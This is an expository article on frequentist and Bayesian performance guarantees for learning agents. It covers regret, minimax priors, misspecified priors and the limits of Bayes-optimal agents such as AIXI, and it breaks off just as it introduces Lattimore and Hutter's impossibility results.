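# Frequentist and Bayesian performance guarantees for learning agents in unknown environments

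## What does it mean to guarantee that a learning agent will do well?

A performance guarantee for a learning agent is a theorem that bounds how much the agent loses by not knowing its environment in advance. The agent may be a program that sets prices on a website or an idealised, purely theoretical reasoner. Either way, it must act while still learning how the environment responds, so some of its early actions will be poor. Many such theorems come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with earning reward in an unknown system.

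A theorem guaranteeing that a learning agent will do well can be frequentist or Bayesian. A frequentist guarantee holds in every environment in some set, while a Bayesian guarantee holds on average over the set, with each environment weighted by how plausible it seemed beforehand. An agent can do very well on average and still fail completely in one of the environments it might face.

### Agents and environments

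In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a commuter's problem that has most of the features of the general problem. Each morning the commuter can walk, which takes 30 minutes, or wait for a bus, which takes 5 minutes once it arrives. The timetable is unreliable, and on some days no bus comes. The commuter has to decide how long to wait before walking. Leaving early reveals little about the buses, but waiting a long time wastes much of the morning if no bus comes.

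The commuter is the agent. An action is the agent's choice at one time-step, here the number of minutes to wait today. An observation is the information the agent receives in return, here either the time the bus arrived or only the fact that it had not arrived before the commuter left. A reward is a score for the step, say between 0 and 1, that is higher for quicker journeys. The environment is the rule that gives the probability of the next observation, given the whole history of actions and observations (the reward can be part of the observation). A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action from that history. A learning algorithm is therefore a policy. For example, "Try different waiting times for two months, then keep to the one that worked best" is a policy because it determines the next action from the history.

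A performance guarantee also depends on how long the agent acts. With a finite horizon T, the agent's total reward is the sum of its rewards over T steps. Over an infinite horizon that sum can grow without limit, so theorists use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and score rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … by (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …). *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* explains that the factor (1 − γ) keeps the total between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Moving γ towards 1, like lengthening a finite horizon, gives the agent more time to explore with little effect on its score.

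The agent does not know its environment, but it starts with a hypothesis class, the set of environments that its designer built it to handle. For the commuter, this might be every possible distribution of arrival times, with each day independent of the last. A prior is a probability distribution over the hypothesis class, chosen before any data arrive. A commuter who has heard good things about the route would put most of the prior on distributions where the bus comes quickly. As Lattimore and Szepesvári point out, an agent with a larger class starts with less knowledge. A rich enough class can model almost anything, but we can prove very little about it.

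### Regret

Total reward is a poor measure of learning, since in a town with dreadful buses every policy does badly. Regret corrects for this by comparing the agent with a policy that knew the environment from the start. Write V(π, μ, T) for the expected total reward of policy π over T steps in environment μ, and V\*(μ, T) for the highest expected total reward that any policy obtains there. Then

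Regret(π, μ, T) = V\*(μ, T) − V(π, μ, T).

The benchmark policy is based on full knowledge of the probabilities but no advance knowledge of the outcomes. In the commuter's case, it takes into account how often the bus is more than ten minutes late, but not whether the bus will be that late today.

In a single environment zero regret is easy. A policy that learns nothing and simply plays the best strategy for that environment attains it, as O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, observe. A guarantee becomes interesting only when one policy has to cope with a whole class H. A frequentist guarantee then has the form

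Regret(π, μ, T) ≤ B(μ, T) for every environment μ in H,

where the bound B may depend on features of the environment such as its size. The largest regret over the class is the worst-case regret, and O'Donoghue and colleagues use "frequentist" and "worst-case" as names for the same objective. It is useful to keep the word "frequentist" a little wider. A proof that average regret vanishes in each environment, at a speed that differs from one environment to the next, is also a frequentist guarantee, even if no single bound covers them all.

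Bayesian regret weights each environment by its prior probability ζ(μ):

BayesRegret(π, ζ, T) = Σ ζ(μ) · Regret(π, μ, T), with the sum over all μ in H.

A Bayesian guarantee is an upper bound on regret averaged over the prior, and the Bayes-optimal policy minimises that average. That policy also has the highest expected reward under the prior, because the average of V\*(μ, T) does not depend on what the agent does. Averaged over a prior, then, regret and reward rank all policies identically. Frequentists and Bayesians can therefore measure the same thing, although *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) makes it sound as though they can't by contrasting minimising regret with maximising expected utility. Their real disagreement is about whether to average over environments at all.

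### What is random

In a frequentist guarantee, the environment is unknown but fixed. Only the observations, the rewards and any random choices the policy makes are random. The commuter's town has one true pattern of arrivals, and the expectation averages over the mornings that pattern could produce. In a Bayesian guarantee, the environment is also random, drawn from the prior, so the expectation averages over towns as well as mornings. If the true town had a tiny prior probability, regret there can be very large without violating the Bayesian bound.

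High-probability bounds limit the regret of nearly every run instead of the mean over runs. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward the agent actually collects falls short of the benchmark by no more than a certain amount, which rises as the tolerated failure probability δ shrinks. The main theorem of *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, by Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, gives a bound of this kind. It depends on δ only through the factor √log(T/δ), so for a run of T = 1,000,000 steps, cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% raises the bound by only about 12%.

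A bound on expected regret still allows rare but very large losses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent with expected regret of 10 over 1,000 steps could have no regret in 99 runs out of 100 and regret of 1,000 in the other. A high-probability bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, rules this out if δ is small enough, but it doesn't limit regret in the runs where it fails. Regret over T steps is at most T even in those runs, so a high-probability bound of B implies expected regret of at most B + δT. Setting δ = 1/T reduces the extra term to 1. In a frequentist theorem, δ bounds the probability of bad luck within one environment and does not measure uncertainty about which environment the agent is in.

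### Two doors

Suppose an agent must choose between door A and door B at the first step, and the choice is final. Behind one door it receives a reward of 1 per step forever, and behind the other it receives 0. The hypothesis class contains two environments, one where A is the rewarding door and one where B is. This is a version of an example that *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* traces to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who called it HeavenHell.

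Suppose the prior assigns 99% probability to door A giving the reward and 1% to door B. An agent that chooses A has regret 0 if A gives the reward and T if B does, so its Bayesian regret is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × T = 0.01T. No policy has a lower Bayesian regret. An agent that flips a fair coin has regret T/2 in both environments, so its Bayesian regret is also T/2, fifty times as high. But its worst-case regret is lower, at T/2 compared with T for the agent that chooses A.

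No agent does better than the coin flip by that standard. An agent that picks A with probability p has expected regret pT where B pays and (1 − p)T where A pays. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. The agent that chose A used its information as well as anyone could, but in the unlikely environment it earns nothing forever, because by the time it learns that A doesn't pay, it can't switch to B.

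### Why slow growth counts as learning

Bayesian regret of 0.01T is much smaller than T/2, but the agent still loses an average of 0.01 per step however long it lives. Theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that Regret/T tends to zero. Lattimore and Szepesvári treat this as the mark of a good learner. If regret is √T, the average loss per step is 0.1 after 100 steps, 0.01 after 10,000 and 0.001 after a million. The agent may keep making mistakes, but it loses a shrinking share of the reward it could have earned.

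The lecture notes *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* explicitly link regret to learning for an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options with fixed average rewards. Each inferior option's contribution to regret is the gap between its average reward and the best one, multiplied by the expected number of times the agent picks it. An agent that keeps picking inferior options in the same proportions has linear regret and has learned nothing. Regret is sublinear only if the share of inferior picks shrinks to zero. An agent can achieve this in one environment by happening to favour the best option from the start, but it has to use what it observes to achieve it in environments with different best options.

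O'Donoghue and colleagues describe a pair of environments in which, as with the doors, one action is enough to reveal which environment is the true one, but the agent can still act on the discovery. One action always pays 1. Another always pays 2 in the good environment and −2 in the bad one. (The remaining actions pay slightly less than 1 and can be ignored.) Suppose the agent tries the uncertain action once. If it pays 2, the agent stays with it and has no regret. If it pays −2, the agent goes back to the safe action with a regret of 3. Its regret therefore never exceeds 3, however large T is. O'Donoghue and colleagues add that no algorithm has a better worst case, but strictly this is true only of deterministic algorithms. An agent that skips the test with probability 3/(T + 3) lowers its worst-case expected regret to 3T/(T + 3), which is only slightly less than 3 when T is large.

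A hypothesis class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each horizon T, for which Regret/T goes to zero in every member of the class as T grows. With discounting, the same definition applies to regret in the normalised score as γ approaches 1. The policy may depend on the horizon because an agent with a thousand steps has room for more exploration than an agent with ten. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the rule of thumb that a class is learnable if no mistake made over a short period loses too much reward in any of its environments. The class with two doors is not learnable, since for every horizon the regrets in its two environments add up to T. The first choice there is a trap, meaning that the agent can cause itself an irreversible loss.

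Sample complexity is the number of steps or episodes that an agent needs before it is near-optimal with a stated probability. An episode is a stretch of interaction after which the environment resets. Regret bounds can often be converted into sample-complexity bounds, and vice versa. If regret grows like √T, the average loss per step falls below ε after roughly 1/ε² steps, so halving ε quadruples the number of steps. In the other direction, Auer and colleagues note that earlier sample-complexity bounds of order 1/ε³ translate into regret of order T^(2/3) at best.

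### Standard types of environment

In a bandit, the odds of each outcome depend only on the current action, so nothing the agent does today affects what it can earn tomorrow. The commuter faces a bandit if each day's buses are independent of the past. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, the name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied learning in animals and people. Their human trials used a machine with two levers and unknown random pay-offs, called a "two-armed bandit" after the slang for a slot machine.

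In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the current state, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and the agent's action. A commuter who owns a bicycle faces an MDP, because whether the bicycle is at home or at the office this morning depends on how the commuter travelled yesterday.

The diameter of an MDP measures how hard it is to get around in. For each pair of states, take the policy that makes the journey from one to the other fastest on average. The diameter D is the longest of these average travel times:

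D = max over states s, s′ of (min over policies π of the expected time to reach s′ from s under π).

Auer and colleagues proposed this measure because an exploring agent may land in a bad part of the MDP and need about D steps to return, losing up to about D in reward on the way. The world with two doors has infinite diameter, since an agent behind one door can't get behind the other under any policy.

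In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the state is hidden, and the agent gets only observations that give partial information about it. For example, a commuter who isn't told whether bus drivers are on strike might have to infer a strike from buses not arriving.

### Where the words come from

In statistics, frequentists treat an unknown quantity as fixed and assign probabilities only to data that would vary over repeated trials. Bayesians also assign probabilities to the unknown quantity and revise them by Bayes' rule as data come in. Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions, brought together in a 1950 book, extended the frequentist view from estimation to choice. He scored a procedure by its risk, meaning its expected loss in each possible state of the world, and studied procedures that minimise the highest risk across those states. Leonard Savage argued in 1954,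 from axioms about consistent preferences, that a rational person maximises expected utility under a personal probability distribution.

Wald's criterion becomes the worst-case regret of a learning agent when regret is the loss. Savage's criterion selects the Bayes-optimal policy when the personal probabilities are a prior over environments. According to Murphy, a Bayesian designer can use prior knowledge, and the right amount of exploration follows from the prior without further design, at least when exact computation is possible, whereas a designer who minimises worst-case regret needs no prior but has to devise the exploration by hand. The two criteria are still mathematically connected, because under suitable conditions a policy with the lowest worst-case regret is also Bayes-optimal for some especially unfavourable prior. O'Donoghue and colleagues credit this result to Wald.

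## When does one kind of guarantee imply the other?

A frequentist bound that holds uniformly over a class H of environments is also a Bayesian bound. Bayesian regret is the average of the regrets in each environment, weighted by the prior, so if regret is at most B(T) in every environment in H, Bayesian regret is too. This holds for every prior on H, so the designer doesn't need to choose one.

The result is weaker when the bound differs between environments, because Bayesian regret is then at most the average of B(μ, T) under the prior. Suppose B(μ, T) is proportional to the diameter of μ. If the prior gives diameter k a weight proportional to 1/k², the average diameter is infinite, so the averaged bound is useless even though every MDP the prior covers has a finite diameter. The prior must also give weight only to environments that the theorem covers. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) warn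 in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* that bounds for environments with fixed probabilities don't carry over to priors over environments whose probabilities change.

### Dividing by the prior weight

Getting from a Bayesian bound to a frequentist one is more expensive. No policy beats the best policy for an environment, so every term in the sum that defines Bayesian regret is at least zero. A single term therefore can't exceed the whole sum, which means that ζ(μ) · Regret(π, μ, T) ≤ BayesRegret(π, ζ, T). Dividing by the prior weight gives

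Regret(π, μ, T) ≤ BayesRegret(π, ζ, T) / ζ(μ).

Suppose Bayesian regret is 100 and the true environment has prior weight 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Regret in that environment is then at most 100 × 2²⁰, or about 10⁸. Regret over T steps never exceeds T, so this bound is no tighter than the trivial one until T passes about 100 million.

Weights this small are normal in a large class. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, discusses a prior that gives an environment a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Even if that program is only 20 bits long, which is less than three characters of ordinary text, the weight is roughly one in a million. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the factor (one divided by the weight) is roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

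No proof can remove this factor in general, because the bound is exact in the two-door example. If the agent is 99% confident in door A but door B pays, the inequality bounds its loss by 0.01T/0.01 = T, and it does lose T.

### Countable classes

The factor matters much less in the long run, because the prior weight of the true environment stays fixed while T grows. Suppose the class is countable (its members can be listed as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …) and the prior gives every member positive weight. Then for any family of policies, one for each horizon, BayesRegret/T goes to zero if and only if Regret/T goes to zero in every member of the class.

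One direction follows from the inequality. If BayesRegret/T goes to zero, it still does so after we divide it by the constant ζ(μ).

In the other direction, if Regret/T goes to zero in every member of the list, BayesRegret/T goes to zero too. For any ε > 0, finitely many members at the start of the list carry at least 1 − ε/2 of the prior weight. Average regret per step never exceeds 1, so the remaining members together contribute at most ε/2 to BayesRegret/T. Because there are finitely many early members, Regret/T is below ε/2 in all of them from some horizon on. Beyond that horizon, BayesRegret/T is below ε. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the same argument for discounted rewards.

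It follows that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable countable class. If the class is learnable, some family of policies has vanishing average regret in each member, and so vanishing average Bayesian regret. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest Bayesian regret, so its average Bayesian regret also vanishes, and by the theorem it learns each member. The proof works without knowing what the successful policies look like. Hutter proved this result and applied it to ergodic MDPs, roughly those in which the agent can always get back to every state.

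The argument also bounds regret at finite horizons. If some policy has regret of at most f(T) in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy has regret of at most f(T)/ζ(μ) in environment μ. The Bayes-optimal policy may therefore take far longer than a policy designed without a prior to learn an environment with low prior probability ζ(μ).

The theorem is about average reward over a whole lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a later version about expected future reward, given the history so far. In that version, a separate exploring policy generates the history, and the Bayes-optimal policy becomes near-optimal on it. This doesn't imply that the Bayes-optimal policy becomes near-optimal on the history it generates itself, because it may explore less.

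### Rates and uncountable classes

The theorem for countable classes doesn't give rates, and rates carry over differently in the two directions. If Bayesian regret is at most C√T, regret in each environment is at most (C/ζ(μ))√T, so the rate is still √T and only the constant gets worse. But in an infinite class the weights ζ(μ) must shrink towards zero, so no single constant holds for every environment.

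In the other direction, even the rate can get worse. Suppose the kth environment on the list has prior weight 2⁻ᵏ, and the agent's regret there equals T until it reaches 4ᵏ and then stops growing. In every environment, the agent eventually stops making mistakes. Yet when T is a power of 4, its Bayesian regret is 3√T − 2, because at any horizon it still hasn't finished learning some environments. If the prior puts more weight on environments far down the list, Bayesian regret can grow almost as fast as T.

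Uncountable classes, such as all bandits whose pay-off probabilities are real numbers, are a bigger problem. A prior can give positive weight to only countably many members, because at most n members can have a weight of 1/n or more. All the others have weight zero, so applying the inequality to them would mean dividing by zero.

A small example shows that the theorem itself fails, not just its proof. Let each environment be an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, which the agent sees one digit at a time whatever it does. Action A always gives a reward of 1/2. Action B gives a reward of 1 if the sequence is all 0s, and 0 otherwise. This class is easy to learn, since an agent that tries B once and then sticks with the better action never has regret above 1/2.

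Now let the prior treat the digits as fair coin flips. The all-zeros sequence has probability zero, even after a million 0s in a row. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore never tries B. Its Bayesian regret is zero, but its regret in the all-zeros environment is T/2.

The designer could repair this example by giving the all-zeros sequence positive weight, but can't give positive weight to each of uncountably many environments. However, a policy often has similar regret in similar environments. If regret varies by at most η across some neighbourhood N of μ, then regret in μ is at most BayesRegret/ζ(N) + η, so the weight of the neighbourhood replaces the weight of μ in the bound. The neighbourhood usually has to shrink as T grows, because nearby environments become easier to tell apart. For example, coins with biases of 0.500 and 0.501 are hard to tell apart after a thousand flips but easy after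 ten million.

### Least favourable priors

So far the prior has been fixed. A different connection appears if we ask which prior is worst for the agent. Any policy's largest regret is at least as large as its average regret, so the lowest Bayesian regret achievable under any prior is a lower limit on the worst-case regret of every policy. The minimax theorem for regret states that, under technical conditions, the best of these lower limits is exact:

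min over π of (max over μ of Regret(π, μ, T)) = max over ζ of (min over π of BayesRegret(π, ζ, T)).

On the left, the agent commits to a policy and faces the worst environment for it. On the right, an opponent commits to a prior and the agent replies with the Bayes-optimal policy. A prior that achieves the maximum on the right is called least favourable.

In the two-door example, let q be the prior probability that A pays. The Bayes-optimal agent opens the likelier door and has Bayesian regret T · min(q, 1 − q), which reaches its maximum of T/2 at q = 1/2. The coin flip's worst-case regret is also T/2, so the two sides are equal.

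The reason they agree is easiest to see geometrically. For a class of n environments, plot each policy as a point with n coordinates, one for its regret in each environment. The agent can choose between policies at random, so the attainable points form a convex set. Let v be the best worst-case regret. No attainable point has all its coordinates below v, so a flat surface separates the attainable points from the region where every coordinate is below v. The direction perpendicular to that surface has no negative coordinates. Rescaling its coordinates to add up to 1 gives a prior under which every policy has Bayesian regret of at least v. In the doors example, the attainable points lie on the line from (0, T) to (T, 0). The direction perpendicular to this line is (1, 1), so the prior is 50/50.

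Limits may fail to exist in larger problems, so these need more care. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) assumes a finite set of outcomes, which is enough for John von Neumann's original theorem on two-player games. Lattimore and Szepesvári need only a finite set of actions. They study partial monitoring, where the agent may not see its own losses, and consider priors that put all their weight on finitely many environments. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, require finitely many decisions, bounded rewards and countably many possible outcomes in each environment, but expect that much weaker conditions would be enough. For MDPs with continuous states and actions, Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based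 on Duality*, prove the theorem when the unknown parameters range over a compact set (for a list of numbers, a closed and bounded region) and regret is bounded and varies continuously with them.

### Existence without an algorithm

The minimax theorem lets researchers prove frequentist bounds by Bayesian methods. They first show that for every prior, some policy has Bayesian regret of at most B(T). The theorem then implies that a single policy has regret of at most B(T), or an arbitrarily small amount more, in every environment. Foster and colleagues note that proving the Bayesian bound can be the easier task.

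*Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015) uses this method for a problem in which an opponent chooses a convex loss function each round and the agent learns only the loss at the point it picks. In one dimension, the regret over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Lattimore and Szepesvári apply the method to bandits with k actions, where an opponent fixes all the losses in advance and regret is measured against the best single action. They prove that some policy has regret of at most √(2kT), half the best earlier bound of √(8kT). With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this lowers the bound from about 894 to about 447.

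Neither proof supplies the policy. The Bayesian half gives one policy for each prior, and these policies can all differ. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) points out that a method for turning any prior into a good policy for that prior is not an algorithm for an agent without a prior.

Even knowing the least favourable prior wouldn't be enough to identify the minimax policy. Under the 50/50 prior, "always open A" and "always open B" are both Bayes-optimal, with Bayesian regret T/2, but each has worst-case regret T. The minimax policy is the even mixture of the two. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) stress this point in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* and compute such mixtures for small sets of MDPs with a horizon of five steps. In their tests with 16 MDPs, the minimax policy had a much better worst case than the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior.

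The least favourable prior also depends on the problem, so a designer can't reuse the same one everywhere. For bandits with two actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1, Kleine Buening and colleagues searched for it among Beta distributions, a standard family of priors for an unknown probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, the least favourable prior they found was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each action, which puts slightly more weight near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does. The result changed with the discount factor and the number of actions.

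### Regret against the Bayes-optimal policy

A more lenient benchmark than the policy that knows the true environment is the Bayes-optimal policy, which knows only the prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the shortfall against it Bayes-optimal regret and show that the two quantities differ by a fixed amount:

Bayesian regret of π = Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policy + Bayes-optimal regret of π.

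The first term on the right is the unavoidable regret from not knowing the environment. The second is the additional regret from using the prior badly. With a 99% prior on door A, the first term is 0.01T. The agent that opens A has no Bayes-optimal regret, while the coin-flipping agent has 0.49T.

An agent can therefore have zero Bayes-optimal regret and learn nothing. The minimax theorem also fails for this quantity. For any prior, the Bayes-optimal policy scores zero, so the right-hand side of the equation is always zero. The left-hand side is positive whenever two environments in the class have no optimal policy in common, and it is T/2 in the doors example. A proof that a practical algorithm performs nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal policy is useful, but it gives a frequentist guarantee only with a separate proof that the Bayes-optimal policy has low Bayesian regret.

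### Acting on the wrong prior

A Bayesian guarantee assumes that the average uses the agent's own prior. Suppose instead that environments really do come from some distribution ζ, such as the tastes of new visitors to a news website, and the agent's prior ζ′ is only an estimate of it. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the loss for Thompson sampling. At each step this algorithm draws one possible environment from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best there. If R(ζ, ζ′) is its expected total reward when the truth comes from ζ and the agent starts from ζ′, then

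|R(ζ, ζ) − R(ζ, ζ′)| ≤ 2T² · TV(ζ, ζ′) · B.

B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event.

The factor T² arises because the wrong prior changes the course of a run with probability at most 2T · TV, and a changed run loses at most B on each of T steps. If TV is 0.001 and B is 1, the loss over ten steps is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 2,000, which is more than the agent's maximum total reward. Simchowitz and colleagues show that only the constant can be improved in a bound that holds for all priors. The cases they use to show this have many more actions than steps, so the agent never gets to try most of the actions.

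An exactly Bayes-optimal agent is less sensitive than this. With rewards between 0 and 1, any fixed policy's total lies between 0 and T, so switching from ζ′ to ζ changes its expected total by at most T · TV. The agent's policy is the best one under ζ′. The switch can lower its expected total by at most T · TV and raise that of the best policy under ζ by at most T · TV, so the agent falls short of that policy by at most 2T · TV. If door A pays with probability 51% and the agent believes the probability is 49%, it opens B and loses 0.02T on average, within the bound of 0.04T. However, computing the Bayes-optimal policy is usually intractable.

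These bounds are for short runs and small errors. Over long runs, as Simchowitz and colleagues note, it is usually enough for the prior to contain a "grain of truth", meaning some positive weight on the true environment. That is the condition in the theorem for countable classes, which also requires the class to be learnable. Nor do the bounds help to turn a Bayesian guarantee into a frequentist one. A single fixed environment μ corresponds to a ζ with all its weight on μ, and the distance from that to the agent's prior is 1 − ζ′(μ), which is close to 1 in any large class. (If the prior gives the truth no weight at all, the agent faces the nonrealizable case, which needs different tools.)

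### Beliefs chosen by the algorithm

Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, found a way to use Bayesian updating without assuming that a prior is correct. Each round, their agent constructs a new "algorithmic belief", chosen to be as unfavourable as possible, and updates it.

Suppose there are K actions. The agent keeps a reference distribution q over which action is best, starting with equal probabilities. A belief ν is a joint distribution over the environment and its best action. Each round the agent looks for the ν that maximises

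expected regret this round − (1/η) · (expected information gained about the best action) − (1/η) · (distance of ν from q),

where η is a positive number that the designer sets. The distance compares q with the probabilities that ν gives to each action being best. Xu and Zeevi name the whole expression the Algorithmic Information Ratio, or AIR. A belief scores highly if the agent would lose a lot under it and learn little from the loss, without straying far from q. The agent then acts, observes the result, updates ν by Bayes' rule, and keeps only the updated probabilities of each action being best. Those become the next q, and the agent discards the rest of the belief.

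The frequentist bound comes from following the probability q gives to one fixed action a. That probability starts at 1/K and can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can rise by at most log K over the whole run. Because ν is the worst case, the expected regret against a in any round, whatever the true environment, is at most that round's AIR plus 1/η times the expected rise in the logarithm. The agent can't keep losing to a without q shifting towards a, and q can shift only so far. Adding up the rounds gives

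Regret ≤ (log K)/η + the sum of the AIR values.

If the agent also draws its action from q each round, the method becomes a version of Thompson sampling that needs no prior. With K actions and T rounds, its regret is of order √(KT log K), even when an adversary chooses the rewards.

For rewards of 0 or 1, Xu and Zeevi derive a simplified update with an explicit formula. With two equally likely actions and η = 0.1, a reward of 1 raises the chosen action's probability to about 0.525, and a reward of 0 lowers it to about 0.475. In simulations with 16 actions, this algorithm roughly matched Thompson sampling when the reward probabilities were fixed, and beat EXP3, the standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, on reward sequences taken from a Jackson Pollock painting. The simulations are weaker evidence than the theorem because the best η varied by problem and Xu and Zeevi used initial tuning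 to choose the range of values they tested.

The method also turns some existence proofs into algorithms. For convex bandits in d dimensions, a non-constructive argument had already given regret of about d^2.5 · √T, and a version of Xu and Zeevi's algorithm attains the same bound. But its running time is polynomial in eᵈ · T, so it grows exponentially with the dimension.

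## What does a Bayes-optimal agent fail to guarantee?

As the horizon grows, Bayes-optimal policies learn every countable hypothesis class that any family of policies can learn. This theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that discounts the future at a fixed rate, because its horizon never grows, or for an agent whose hypothesis class is too wide for any family of policies to learn. AIXI, the standard theoretical model of a general-purpose Bayesian agent, has such a class, and most of what we know about the limits of Bayes-optimality comes from studying AIXI.

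### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. Its hypothesis class contains every environment that a computer program could simulate (strictly, every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). Its prior is the 2⁻ᴷ weighting from earlier, which favours environments with short programs. Equivalently, one can feed random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and treat whatever program comes up as the environment, with short programs coming up more often. At each step AIXI updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can do this calculation exactly.

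Like any Bayes-optimal agent, AIXI is optimal only on average, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that it doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the same average as a measure of intelligence in 2007, so AIXI gets the top score by definition. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions.

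AIXI also learns to predict the results of its actions. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves this for any Bayesian agent whose prior gives the true environment positive weight. With probability 1, the future reward the agent expects from the policy it follows converges to the reward that policy really earns. This frequentist guarantee covers only the policy the agent is following, so its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong forever.

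Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, prove a similar result for Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. If the agents' hypotheses include the truth, their predictions converge, and the agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs. Such a policy can still be poor if the agent's beliefs are wrong about an action it hasn't tried.

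### When it is rational not to look

A two-armed bandit shows how this happens. The known arm always pays 0.5. With probability p, the unknown arm pays 1 on every pull; otherwise, it pays 0 on every pull. A single pull therefore reveals what the unknown arm always pays.

Suppose the agent pulls the unknown arm once and then sticks with whichever arm is better. If the unknown arm is good, the agent earns 1 per step from the start, for a normalised score of 1. If it is bad, the agent loses one step and then earns 0.5 for ever, for a score of γ/2. The trial is worthwhile if

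p + (1 − p) · γ/2 > 1/2, which is the same as p > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091. An agent with p = 0.05 expects 0.4775 from a trial and 0.5 from the known arm, so it pulls the known arm. It learns nothing about the other arm from that pull, so its beliefs stay the same and it makes the same choice at every later step. If the unknown arm is good, the agent loses 0.5 per step forever, even though it correctly predicts the 0.5 it receives each time.

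There are no traps here, since the agent could switch arms at any time, and its reasoning is correct. It values the distant future too little for the information to be worth a trial. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.0099 and the agent tries the arm at once. For p = 0.05, the switch comes at a discount factor of about 0.947. However small p is, some discount factor below 1 makes the trial worthwhile. This is why learnability results let γ approach 1 and give no guarantee for an agent with one particular γ.

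### Asymptotic optimality

For an agent with a fixed discount function we need a different standard. Let h be the history up to step t, and let the gap at step t be

gap(t) = V\*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h).

Here V(π, μ, h) is the expected discounted reward from step t onwards if the agent follows π in environment μ, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V\*(μ, h) is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. An asymptotically optimal policy closes this gap in every environment of the class. Theorists use several versions:

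- Strong asymptotic optimality: gap(t) goes to zero with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected value of gap(t) goes to zero.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average of gap(1), …, gap(t) goes to zero with probability 1.

Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose one arm of a bandit gives reward 0 and the other gives reward 1, and an agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent is weakly optimal because the fraction of steps on which it pulls the bad arm goes to 0. It isn't optimal in mean because its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimal value at every step that is a power of 2.

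All of these are frequentist guarantees without a rate. Unlike regret, they compare the agent with a benchmark policy that starts from the agent's current history instead of from the beginning. In the two-door example, an agent behind the wrong door has a gap of zero, since no policy can earn anything from there. An agent can therefore be asymptotically optimal even if it falls into a trap.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

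Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and his result covers every Bayes-optimal agent whose prior gives positive weight to all computable environments. The proof in Leike's thesis starts with an environment where one action, "stay", gives a reward of 1/2. The other action, "explore", leads into a corridor so long that the agent receives almost no reward within its planning horizon.

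Suppose the agent explored infinitely often here. The true value of its policy on entering the corridor would approach zero over successive visits. Its predictions about its own policy converge to the truth, so its estimate of that value would also approach zero. But this environment is deterministic and never contradicts the data, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. The agent therefore always expects at least w/2, a fixed positive number, from staying. A Bayes-optimal agent wouldn't choose a plan worth almost zero over one worth at least w/2, so it can explore only finitely many times.

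A second environment could be identical until the agent has explored for the last time, and then give a reward of 1 for exploring. The agent sees the same history in both environments, so it keeps staying. At every later step it gets a reward of 1/2 when it could get 1, a gap of 1/2.

The two-armed bandit helps explain why no prior avoids this problem. There is a computable environment where exploring becomes worthwhile at step 1,000, another where it becomes worthwhile at step 1,001, and so on for every later step. Their prior weights add up to at most 1, so the total weight on changes after step t shrinks to zero as t grows. Eventually that weight is too small to justify the reward the agent expects to lose by exploring again. Orseau called this the "good enough" effect.

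### What no agent can do

Orseau's theorem is about Bayesian agents. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked whether any agent could do better in the class of all deterministic computable environments, and they proved three limits.

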